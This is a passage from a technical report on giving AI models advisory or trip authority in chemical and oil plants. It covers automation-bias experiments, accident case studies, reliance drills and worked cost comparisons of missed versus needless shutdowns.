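A model that can block a trip has to meet a much higher standard. The separator's estimated accident frequency is about 8 per million years, and the illustrative limit is 10. If the model wrongly blocked more than about 0.45% of necessary trips, the accident frequency would exceed that limit. To be 95% confident that the model stays below that error rate, the company would need about 660 real demands with no wrong decisions. At one demand every ten years, that would take about 6,600 plant-years.

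## Whether operators catch the AI's mistakes

A model that has learned from very few emergencies will misjudge some new ones. Many companies count on the operator to notice and either reject the model's advice or press the shutdown button. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people catch such mistakes, though mostly with students and simulations.

### Automation bias and two problems that resemble it

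Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to report. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) calls these commission errors and omission errors. Suppose unreacted material is building up in the cooled reactor. The operator makes a commission error by keeping the feed running because the model wrongly diagnosed a faulty temperature sensor, or an omission error by never checking the cooling flow because the model gave no warning.

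Both errors matter even when the model has no formal authority to shut the plant down. An operator who accepts its assessment that the plant is safe will not start a manual shutdown. Conventional automatic trips still work, so automation bias is most dangerous for hazards that have no such trip.

Even an operator who realises that the model is wrong may have lost the skill to control the unit by hand. After hundreds of false warnings, an operator may also come to distrust the model and ignore a correct one. The remedies can conflict, since training that makes operators more sceptical of the model reduces automation bias but may also lead them to reject good advice.

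### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, often in situations the designers did not foresee.

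Automation makes it harder both to monitor a process and to take it over. Bainbridge pointed to research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires a feel for how the process responds and an up-to-date picture of its condition, and operators get both from running it. An operator who has spent five years watching a model adjust a distillation column may not know how the column reacts to each valve, which adjusting it by hand every day would have taught them. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned their skills on manual ones, and that later generations would not have that experience.

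Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. A better model can still make a plant safer, even if operators get worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a model misses 10 emergencies in 100 and operators catch seven of those, leaving three accidents. If a better model misses only one, there is at most one accident, even if the operators catch nothing. But a company that assumed its operators would still catch seven in ten of the missed emergencies would greatly underestimate the remaining risk.

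### How often people follow a wrong diagnosis

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. The participant then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes. As in a control room, the participant has other tasks to do at the same time.

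Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, divided 56 engineering students into four groups. One worked without help, and the other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. For most faults, this meant opening two to four readings. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main session, the aid gave a wrong one.

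| Help available | Participants who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, and actions that the aid carried out once the participant agreed | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. With so small a sample, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 58%, and the differences between the three aids could be due to chance. The last aid needed the user's consent to make a repair, and more than a third of that group agreed to the wrong one.

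The aids still helped on the other faults. Participants with an aid diagnosed almost all of them correctly, while those without one averaged about 91%. If people consistently followed wrong advice 43% of the time, they would do better without an aid only if it were wrong in more than about one case in five. This suggests that aids would help with everyday faults. But a model trained on few emergencies is more likely to be wrong in an emergency, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how much it would help in one.

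Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to expose the mistake. People who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct, while people who missed it did not.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, although the real flow was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

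Companies that want proof of human oversight will have trouble getting it from computer logs. A log can record that an operator opened the right screens before approving the AI's recommendation, but not whether the operator took in what was on them.

### Experience of the aid's failures

The second experiment also tested whether encountering an early failure makes people more careful. It involved 88 engineering students, all using the aid that acted once they agreed. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. At the end, the aid gave both groups a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had encountered the earlier failure followed it (5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20%).

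It made no significant difference whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final mistake. Trust recovered slowly after the early failure, but people who had experienced it still checked about 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for those who had not. The longest sessions lasted only about two hours, so these results can't show whether one bad recommendation would keep an operator careful for a year.

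Bahner and colleagues studied omission errors with 23 students in an earlier version of AutoCAMS. They warned everyone that the aid could fail. For half the group, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of those who had only received the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had apparently learned to pay attention after a single miss.

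But the training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the session, 74% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, in roughly equal proportions in the two groups. They had learned to look for faults when the aid gave no alarm, but not to question its diagnoses. Operators therefore probably need practice with both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

The rates vary too much to apply any of them directly to a plant. In one of Manzey's experiments, 43% of people followed the first wrong diagnosis they faced, compared with 20% in the other, where everyone had an extra practice session. Real operators know their process far better than students know AutoCAMS, but that may not protect them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well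 as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But the AutoCAMS results suggest that the right training can at least reduce it considerably.

Operators also work with the same automation for much longer than students do. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that people sometimes rely on automation too much because it has worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Operators may come to rely too much on a model that has given good advice for three years for the same reason.

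### When the aid is taken away

At the end of the first AutoCAMS experiment, everyone had to work without an aid. Those who had used one were not significantly less accurate in their diagnoses, and they were faster than at the start. But people whose aid had carried out the actions for them had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within range, while those who had carried out the actions themselves had improved with practice.

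This supports a narrow version of Bainbridge's argument, that people lose practice in the part of the work that the automation does. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours with the aid. Manzey and colleagues think their experiment may underestimate the loss of skill in real workplaces, where it would develop over months or years.

If an AI is very good at correcting small problems, operators will get less practice at recognising that a plant needs to stop and at controlling equipment that cannot safely stop at once. Pressing an emergency shutdown button requires no practice, but those skills could weaken without it.

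### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin have run experiments closer to a real control room. In their simulation, a plant makes formaldehyde from methanol, and participants have to deal with faults such as a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank or a temperature problem that could overheat the reactor. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe 92 participants, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, who used one of four set-ups:

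- alarms in no order of importance, with procedures on paper;
- alarms ranked by importance, with procedures on paper;
- ranked alarms, with procedures on the screen;
- ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, with recommendations from an AI.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared the last two set-ups using data from 47 participants. The AI identified the likely cause of a problem, showed a shortened procedure and sometimes suggested an exact valve setting. Participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the correct control actions more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the final consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups.

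The AI's effect on situational awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, is less clear. Abbas and colleagues say the AI improved it, but the group with the AI scored lower in their detailed comparison. That group also became less accurate and had a higher workload when many alarms sounded at once.

None of the scenarios included wrong advice from the AI. The researchers treated its suggestions as the best possible actions and counted departures from them as errors, so someone who copied every suggestion without thinking would have done very well. The experiment therefore shows that good advice helps people act faster, but not whether they would have caught bad advice.

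Amazu and colleagues observed that people do not always defer to an AI. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some did not notice the AI's suggestion immediately. When the suggestion and the procedure seemed to conflict, people tended to stop using the AI. Others turned to it only when they lacked the time to follow the full procedure, which is also when they had the least time to check its suggestions.

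In one mistake unrelated to AI, a participant trying to close a window on the screen pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue.

### What accident reports can show

Accidents show how people behave outside an experiment, but they make it hard to measure how often people fail. *Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) compares 30 accident reports from process plants with 30 involving automated vehicles. It classes over-reliance on automation as the main type of failure in 20% of the process cases and 30% of the vehicle cases. It attributes another 17% of the process cases to passive monitoring, where people were tired or not paying attention.

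The process cases came from CSB investigations. Wen and colleagues describe the selection in two ways, as the 30 most recent completed reports and as a random sample balanced by automation level, type of failure and cause. One author used a tool based on GPT-4o to extract the information, and the other two checked the results. No two coders classified the same reports independently, so it is hard to tell how consistently another team would separate over-reliance from ordinary human error.

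Even if the accidents were coded perfectly, these percentages would not measure how often operators fail. If operators rejected 990 of 1,000 wrong recommendations and the other ten led to accidents, a study of the accidents alone would find that the operators had failed every time. Human intervention was ineffective in 25 of the 30 process accidents, but this does not mean that operators usually fail, because when they succeed there is often no accident to investigate.

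None of the process cases involved AI. They illustrate how people misunderstand conventional automation, but they provide no direct evidence about learned models.

The 2010 Enbridge oil spill in Michigan shows how easily people can mistake a different problem for automation bias. A pipeline burst near Marshall, releasing more than three million litres of crude oil. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2012) found that the control room had received repeated alarms, including some from the leak detection system. Staff attributed them to a gap of vapour in the pipeline, a known cause of misleading readings. They restarted the pipeline twice, pumping in about 81% of the oil that eventually escaped. The leak continued for 17 hours, until someone from outside the company reported it.

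The alarms were right and people explained them away, so this accident is better evidence for the danger of dismissing alarms than for the danger of following a machine's wrong advice. The investigators blamed inadequate training of control-room staff, among other things, and found that staff had not followed a rule to stop the pipeline if they could not resolve such a problem within ten minutes. An automatic shutdown could have stopped the leak much earlier, though one triggered by the same alarms might also have stopped the pipeline for harmless vapour gaps.

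### Over-reliance among the engineers who design safeguards

Engineers can also rely too much on AI when they decide which safeguards a plant needs. Suppose a language model drafts a list of hazards for the separator but leaves out a blocked liquid outlet. Engineers who check only the listed hazards may never ask whether the existing trip covers a blocked outlet. A mistake like this in the hazard analysis can leave a plant unprotected for years, whereas an operator's mistake affects one event.

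Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. In the main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first and the engineer reviews its list, four things reduce the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed:

- the list narrows the range of hazards the engineer considers, leaving 80% of the original chance;
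- checking the list takes up most of the effort, leaving 30% for a wider search;
- the engineer doubts findings that the AI did not make, and keeps only 70% of them;
- managers see how fast the AI works and cut the available time to 60%.

The engineer's chance of adding a missing hazard is then

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086,

and together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68,

or 68% of the hazards. The engineer would have found more without the AI. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, Siddique's formula gives about 90%.

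These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because it cuts the engineer's time only when the AI goes first. Applying the same cut to every arrangement gives a different picture:

| Arrangement | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found with 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| AI first, then engineer | 70% | 68% |
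| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | 67% |

When the engineer has full time, results are much better if the engineer goes first. With a tight deadline, the order hardly matters, and either order is better than an engineer working alone. The model is therefore at least as strong a reason to protect engineers' time as to change the order of work. It assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the effort finds 30% as many hazards, which is probably too pessimistic because people tend to find the obvious hazards first.

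A 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique, provides some indirect evidence for the general concern. AI assistance lowered the consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Today's models can do far more, but it may be harder for an engineer to recognise which tasks are still beyond them.

### Explanations and deciding first

Telling operators that the AI can be wrong is the simplest remedy, but many participants in the AutoCAMS research still followed bad advice after such warnings. European law already expects people who oversee high-risk AI to be aware of automation bias.

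Explanations seem more promising, since an operator who knows why the model reached a conclusion may be able to find the flaw. But an explanation does not help an operator who looks at it without taking it in, and a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who found the AI easier to understand also tended to have better situational awareness, but this was only a correlation, and the advice was never deliberately wrong.

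Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues, whose 2021 study Siddique cites, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. The participants were also choosing healthier ingredients for meals, a task very different from control-room work.

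Having operators make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's advice also takes time, and a shutdown recommendation should not wait for that. A plant could show any recommendation to shut down immediately, but hold back reassuring advice, such as a diagnosis that blames a faulty sensor, until the operator has recorded an opinion. This seems a sensible design for slow hazards, but it still needs testing with operators.

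### Drills with wrong advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI's advice and see whether people reject them. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails companies send their own employees. It defines people as over-reliant only if they follow the AI on a problem they would have solved better alone. A plant would therefore need to know how well its operators perform without the AI, or it could blame them for missing something nobody would have caught.

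The organisers first choose a mistake that is important but not too obvious, and assess what could go wrong. After the drill, they check for unintended harm, explain what happened to the participants and give more training to those who need it. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for a drill during real work and need a separate training environment. Drills that use false advice about an emergency shutdown should also take place in a simulator rather than in a plant full of flammable gas.

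Drills that test whether operators catch the AI's mistakes could make employees anxious or lead them to reject good advice. A plant could check for the second problem by including correct recommendations that look surprising and counting how often operators reject them.

Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills but have not tested whether they reduce over-reliance. The best evidence for them comes from AutoCAMS, where experiencing failures made people more careful within the same session. Showing with 95% confidence that a crew follows wrong advice less than one time in ten would take 29 independent drills without a failure, the same number of demands needed to show that failure rate for a model. Even then, crews who know that drills are common may be more suspicious in the simulator than on an ordinary night shift.

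### Timed exercises with the AI switched off

A company can test whether operators have lost skill by switching the AI off, simulating a fault and measuring how long the crew takes to notice it, find the cause and make the plant safe. Suppose the feed to the cooled reactor has to stop within ten minutes. If crews take six minutes on average but two in ten take more than twelve, the company should not assume that operators fail only one time in ten, even though the average is well within the limit.

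The last part of the first AutoCAMS experiment worked in a similar way and revealed a weakness in manual control that had not shown up while the aid was working. This is reasonable evidence that such exercises can detect a loss of skill, but it does not show how often operators would need to practise to prevent one. The frequency needed probably differs between a task they do every week and an emergency they may never face.

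These exercises cannot show whether operators would catch the AI's mistakes, because everyone knows the AI is off. A crew that diagnoses a fault correctly on its own might still accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI the next day. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, almost all the participants without an aid identified the critical fault correctly, but nearly half of those with an aid did not, although both groups had received the same basic training and could view the same readings.

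## Missed and needless shutdowns compared in numbers

An operator and an AI model will both miss some emergencies and sometimes stop a plant that is running safely. To choose how much authority to give the model, a company therefore has to decide how many needless shutdowns it would accept to prevent one accident, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What a needless shutdown costs

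The most obvious effect of a needless shutdown is lost production. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), who studied false activations of safety systems in the oil and gas industry, also list stress on equipment and hazards while operators restart the plant. *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers, notes that startups and shutdowns often involve flaring and produce extra or unusual waste.

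Sudden temperature changes can damage metal. *Fit for Service Evaluation of Ldpe Tubular Reactor Tubes* describes how this can happen in a reactor that makes polyethylene, a common plastic. A runaway reaction heats the tube, then the safety valve opens and much colder gas rushes through. This hardens the inside of the tube and can shorten its life. The valve has to open in a runaway, so even a necessary shutdown can cause wear.

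Needless, or spurious, trips can also weaken a plant's protection. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest acceptable spurious trip rate for each safety function but gives no formula for calculating it. Ye says engineers often concentrate on failures to trip and are unfamiliar with spurious trip rates.

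*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that fail-safe design also makes a safety system prone to needless shutdowns, because a fault in the system itself can stop a plant that is running normally.

In Ye's formulas, the rate of needless trips depends heavily on the voting arrangement. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false trip signal once in ten years, repairs take a day, and 5% of these faults affect both sensors at once. If either sensor can trip the plant, their rates add up to one needless trip every five years. If both must agree, the plant trips needlessly about once in 200 years, almost always because of a shared fault. If a company gives an AI its own power to trip the plant, the AI's false trips likewise add to those the plant already had.

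### Accidents during startup and shutdown

A needless trip leads to a restart, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) calls startup a "particularly vulnerable time". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) gives several reasons. Instructions may be inexact, feed tanks may be empty and manual valves may be in the wrong position. Operators may have little experience of starting the unit, and may be tired and under pressure to resume production. Of 38 major accidents the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated since 1998, three happened while continuous equipment was starting up, and those three killed 22 people.

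In a digest of such accidents, the CSB states that incidents are five times more frequent during startup than during normal operation, and that half of refinery incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Both figures rest on old data. The first comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses, although AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020) still repeated it. The second comes from *Chemical Processing*, which relied on papers from 1998. *Chemical Processing* also estimated that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in such operations, which would make incidents at least nine times as frequent per hour during them as during normal operation.

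More recent European figures suggest a smaller difference. Concawe (2025), an association of oil companies, counted 204 of the more serious process safety events at its members' refineries, depots and other sites in 2024. Of these, 73% happened in normal operation, a share that has stayed between 66% and 78% since 2017. Another 21 events happened during startup, 10 during planned shutdowns and 2 during emergency shutdowns. If plants still spend less than 10% of their time outside normal operation, events are at least three times as frequent per hour during that time as in normal operation.

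None of these figures measures the risk of restarting after a needless trip. Many startups follow weeks of maintenance, when crews have opened equipment and replaced parts. After a needless trip, the equipment is mostly unchanged, but nobody has had time to prepare for the restart. Concawe's count of two events during emergency shutdowns does not show that such shutdowns are safe, because the association does not report how many such shutdowns took place.

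In 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two people. The company was restarting a pesticide unit after a long stoppage to upgrade its control system. The CSB found that staff had not tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart and that operators had too little training on the new controls. A plant that restarts with a newly installed AI could face the same risks.

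A stopped plant can also become dangerous. At First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, operators shut down a distillation column in 2002 with about 4,500 litres of a raw material for dyes still inside. Steam leaked through valves meant to isolate the column and kept heating the liquid. Five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three workers.

### A reactor that has to stop in the right order

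Companies compress ethylene gas to more than 2,000 times atmospheric pressure to make low-density polyethylene. TU Darmstadt's *Safety Technology* explains that ethylene can decompose spontaneously at high pressure and temperature, releasing a large amount of energy.

In PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, the engineer Gary Rathwell describes the digital controls that such reactors had by 1980. If the controls failed, the operator could not adjust the pressure fast enough to prevent a release, which had been known to break windows a mile away. But according to Rathwell, a "kill switch" would probably have destroyed the compressor building and killed everyone inside. The engineers instead programmed fast automatic sequences that recognised the state of the plant and then gradually reduced the high-pressure circulation, held it steady or resumed it.

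This is one engineer's recollection. The danger lies in stopping the equipment in the wrong way, and polyethylene plants can still have an emergency shutdown. *Learning from Incidents* (Shields, 2016) describes a plant in Leuna, Germany, where any departure from the safe range of temperature and pressure triggers hardwired venting and shutdown. Mahalingam and Ghodasara, engineers at Saudi Aramco, describe emergency shutdown systems with special logic for isolating and venting such plants.

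A needless activation of a safety device probably caused a fire at the Leuna plant in 2014, though nobody was hurt. A small relief valve received a one-second signal to open that was most likely false. The valve opened but did not close properly. Its vent line was blocked, so gas leaked into the reactor area for more than two hours, until a broken electrical cable ignited it. The operator had accepted the alarm without further action because such brief signals had apparently occurred before.

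ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, records a fire at another polyethylene unit. The unit had stopped, apparently through an automatic trip, when the gas pressure at the compressor inlet was too low. Operators restarted the compressor about an hour later, a safety disc broke while the pressure was rising, and the escaping gas caught fire. In another accident in ARIA, the steps taken to shut down an ethylene reactor set off a further decomposition, followed by a leak and an explosion.

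These accidents are a good reason to keep the shutdown sequence fixed under trip-only authority. If the AI could stop a compressor or open a valve on its own, it might make the danger worse even if it had recognised it correctly.

### How likely a hazard must be to justify a shutdown

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, C_f the cost of a needless trip, and C_m the extra cost of missing a real hazard instead of stopping in time. Shutting down carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_f, because the hazard may not be real. Continuing to run carries an expected loss of *p* × C_m. Shutting down is therefore the cheaper choice when

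p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a needless trip costs $1 million and a missed one $500 million, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A company following this rule would accept up to 500 needless trips to prevent one accident.

These costs are invented, but $500 million is realistic for the worst accidents. In *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974-2025*, by the insurance broker Marsh, the totals for different types of accident add up to about $55 billion, or $550 million per accident. Lost business can add much more, and according to Marsh has historically averaged three times the property damage. Most accidents cost far less. The totals don't include the value of lives lost, and counting those lives would be a reason to shut down at an even lower probability.

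The threshold changes greatly if other safeguards might still prevent the accident. The separator's relief valve fails 0.48% of the time and its conventional trip 1.66% of the time. The thresholds below assume that the two fail independently and leave out the small cost of opening the relief valve.

| Protection left if the AI does nothing | Average cost of a miss | Shut down if the hazard is more likely than |
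|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 0.2% |
| Relief valve | $2.4 million | 29% |
| Relief valve and conventional trip | $40,000 | 96% |

An AI should therefore be very sensitive to hazards that nothing else would stop, and should rarely trip the plant for hazards that other safeguards already cover well. The company must still meet its limit on accident frequency, even if a higher trip threshold would be cheaper.

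C_f should include the danger of stopping. If one needless trip in 100 led to a $500 million accident during the restart, the average cost of a needless trip would rise from $1 million to $6 million, and the threshold would rise to about 1.2%. If an abrupt stop would do as much damage as the hazard, as Rathwell feared at the polyethylene plant, the threshold would be 50%.

The rule also assumes that the company knows *p*. A model's score of 0.002 can be used as *p* only if about two in every thousand situations with that score turn out to be real emergencies. The company would need records of thousands of similar situations to tell whether the true figure was 0.1% or 0.4%, and plants have very few emergencies.

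Sometimes there is a third choice, such as cutting the feed. Suppose this costs $100,000 and prevents 80% of the accidents that a full shutdown would prevent. If a full shutdown still costs $1 million and an accident $500 million, cutting the feed is the cheapest response when the probability of a real hazard is between about 0.025% and 0.9%, and a full shutdown is cheaper above that range. A model that can trigger a milder response could therefore act early without stopping the plant every time, provided that response is safe.

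### Four ways to combine an operator and an AI

Suppose an operator alone misses 10% of real demands and an AI alone misses 5%. These figures are also invented. If either may trip the plant and their mistakes are independent, the plant misses a demand only when both fail:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If both must agree, a mistake by either one is enough to prevent the shutdown:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, or 14.5%.

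Requiring the operator and the AI to agree on every shutdown, so that either can refuse the other's command, is worse than relying on the operator alone. Requiring only the AI to get the operator's consent is less harmful, because the operator can still press the shutdown button without the AI.

The 0.5% is probably too low, because the operator and the AI may rely on the same faulty sensor. The operator may also take the AI's silence to mean that all is well, as some participants did in the experiments on automation bias. If the operator misses half of the emergencies that the AI misses, then together they miss 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of emergencies when either may trip the plant, which is five times the earlier figure.

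If the operator still misses 10% of emergencies overall, the miss rate when both must agree falls from 14.5% to 12.5%. More of the operator's and the AI's misses now happen in the same emergencies, so fewer emergencies are missed in total.

With an AI that only advises, the result depends on how the operator responds to a warning and to silence. Let the operator miss 2% of emergencies when the AI warns and 50% when it is silent:

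0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044, or 4.4%.

This is less than half the 10% that the operator would miss without the AI. But if the AI missed more emergencies, its silence would mislead the operator more often. With these figures, the AI helps only if it misses fewer than about one emergency in six. If it misses more, the plant would be safer without it, even though every warning it gave about a real emergency was useful.

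### Counting the needless trips as well

Suppose the AI calls for one needless shutdown a year and the plant faces one real demand every ten years. An AI that catches 95% of real demands would correctly trip the plant 0.095 times a year, so only

0.095 / (0.095 + 1) ≈ 9%

of its trips would be real. Staff might well conclude that the AI was useless. Yet 9% is far above the 0.2% threshold, so if nothing else would prevent a $500 million accident, the trips would be worth their cost.

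The comparison also assumes that the operator alone stops the plant needlessly once in ten years and acts on one in five of the AI's false warnings. The table uses the less optimistic assumption that the operator misses half of the emergencies the AI does not flag. It shows the average yearly cost of missed and needless shutdowns combined, first with no other safeguard and then with one that prevents nine out of ten of the accidents that missed shutdowns would cause.

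| Arrangement | Real demands missed | Needless trips per year | Yearly cost, no other safeguard | Yearly cost, with another safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10% | 0.1 | $5.10 million | $0.60 million |
| AI advises, operator decides | 4.4% | 0.3 | $2.50 million | $0.52 million |
| Either may trip | 2.5% | 1.1 | $2.35 million | $1.23 million |
| Both must agree | 12.5% | 0.2 | $6.45 million | $0.83 million |

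With no other safeguard, letting either one trip the plant costs slightly less than advice, but that advantage would disappear if a needless trip cost more than about $1.2 million. If the AI made only one false call every two years, however, letting either one trip the plant would cost $1.85 million a year, compared with $2.40 million for advice.

When another safeguard prevents most of the accidents, an AI that only advises costs the least, and one that can trip the plant costs more than having no AI at all. This supports giving AI trip-only authority mainly for hazards that have no good automatic protection, and keeping its false trips rare.

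The comparison favours advice in one respect, because it assumes that the operator has time to respond.

Requiring the operator and the AI to agree costs more than relying on the operator alone in either case. With these figures, it misses more emergencies and also causes more needless trips, because the operator goes along with some of the AI's false warnings.

### Wen's two estimates for a separator

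Real plants have more safeguards and more ways for their failures to be connected. In the 2023 paper on the digital divide in process safety, Wen estimated the chance of an accident on a gas-liquid separator in two ways. A simple LOPA calculation treated a disturbance as certain and multiplied the failure probabilities of four safeguards:

0.01 (control system) × 0.1 (operator's response to an alarm) × 0.01 (SIS) × 0.01 (manual shutdown) = 0.0000001,

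or 1 in 10 million.

The other estimate came from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event's probability can depend on the events that lead to it. Wen's network included ten kinds of technical failure and 15 influences on the operator, such as noise, training and fatigue. It gave a probability of 7.62 in a million with the most favourable inputs and 110 in a million with the least favourable. These are 76 and 1,100 times the LOPA figure.

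Treating the safeguards as independent may explain only part of LOPA's lower risk estimate, because Wen also used different inputs for the two methods. In the LOPA calculation, the whole control system fails 1% of the time, while in the network the sensor alone fails at least 10.5% of the time. Measuring how much of the gap comes from dependence would require running both methods on the same inputs. In the invented example of the operator and the AI, where only the dependence changed, the share of missed demands rose fivefold.

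Many of the network's inputs are expert estimates, and Wen accepts that such imprecise ranges are suitable only for comparisons. The chance that the plant gets as far as needing a manual shutdown falls from about 0.29% to 0.13% when Wen switches to the less favourable inputs, which is hard to explain because higher failure probabilities should raise it.

Neither estimate shows how safe a plant with a learned model would be, because Wen leaves controllers that use machine learning for later work.

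Wen also compares these estimates with a baseline of 8.15 in 10,000 for the separator without human intervention. That baseline is unsafe to use, because it appears to confuse the chance that a part fails with the chance that it survives. For a part that fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving for a time *t* without repair is exp(−λt), and the chance of failing is 1 − exp(−λt), the formula that Ye gives for unavailability. Wen lists a pressure sensor with 500 failures per million hours. Over a year of 8,760 hours, λt is 4.38, and

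exp(−4.38) ≈ 0.0125.

The 0.0125 that Wen's table lists as the sensor's probability of failure in one year is its probability of survival, so the sensor would have a 98.75% chance of failing. The figures for the other parts have the same error, so the least reliable parts look the safest. A control valve that fails three times as often as the sensor appears more than 6,000 times less likely to fail.

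The failure rates may be wrong too. The shutdown valve's rate is about 700 times the one the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association uses for a separator's inlet valve, possibly because of a mistake in the units.

The baseline of 8.15 in 10,000 is exactly the sum of the table's values for the control system multiplied by the sum of its values for the safety system. Wen uses the comparison with this baseline to argue that people compensate substantially for failures of automation. The baseline cannot support that claim, though it may be true. The LOPA and network estimates use separate inputs, so this error does not appear to affect them.
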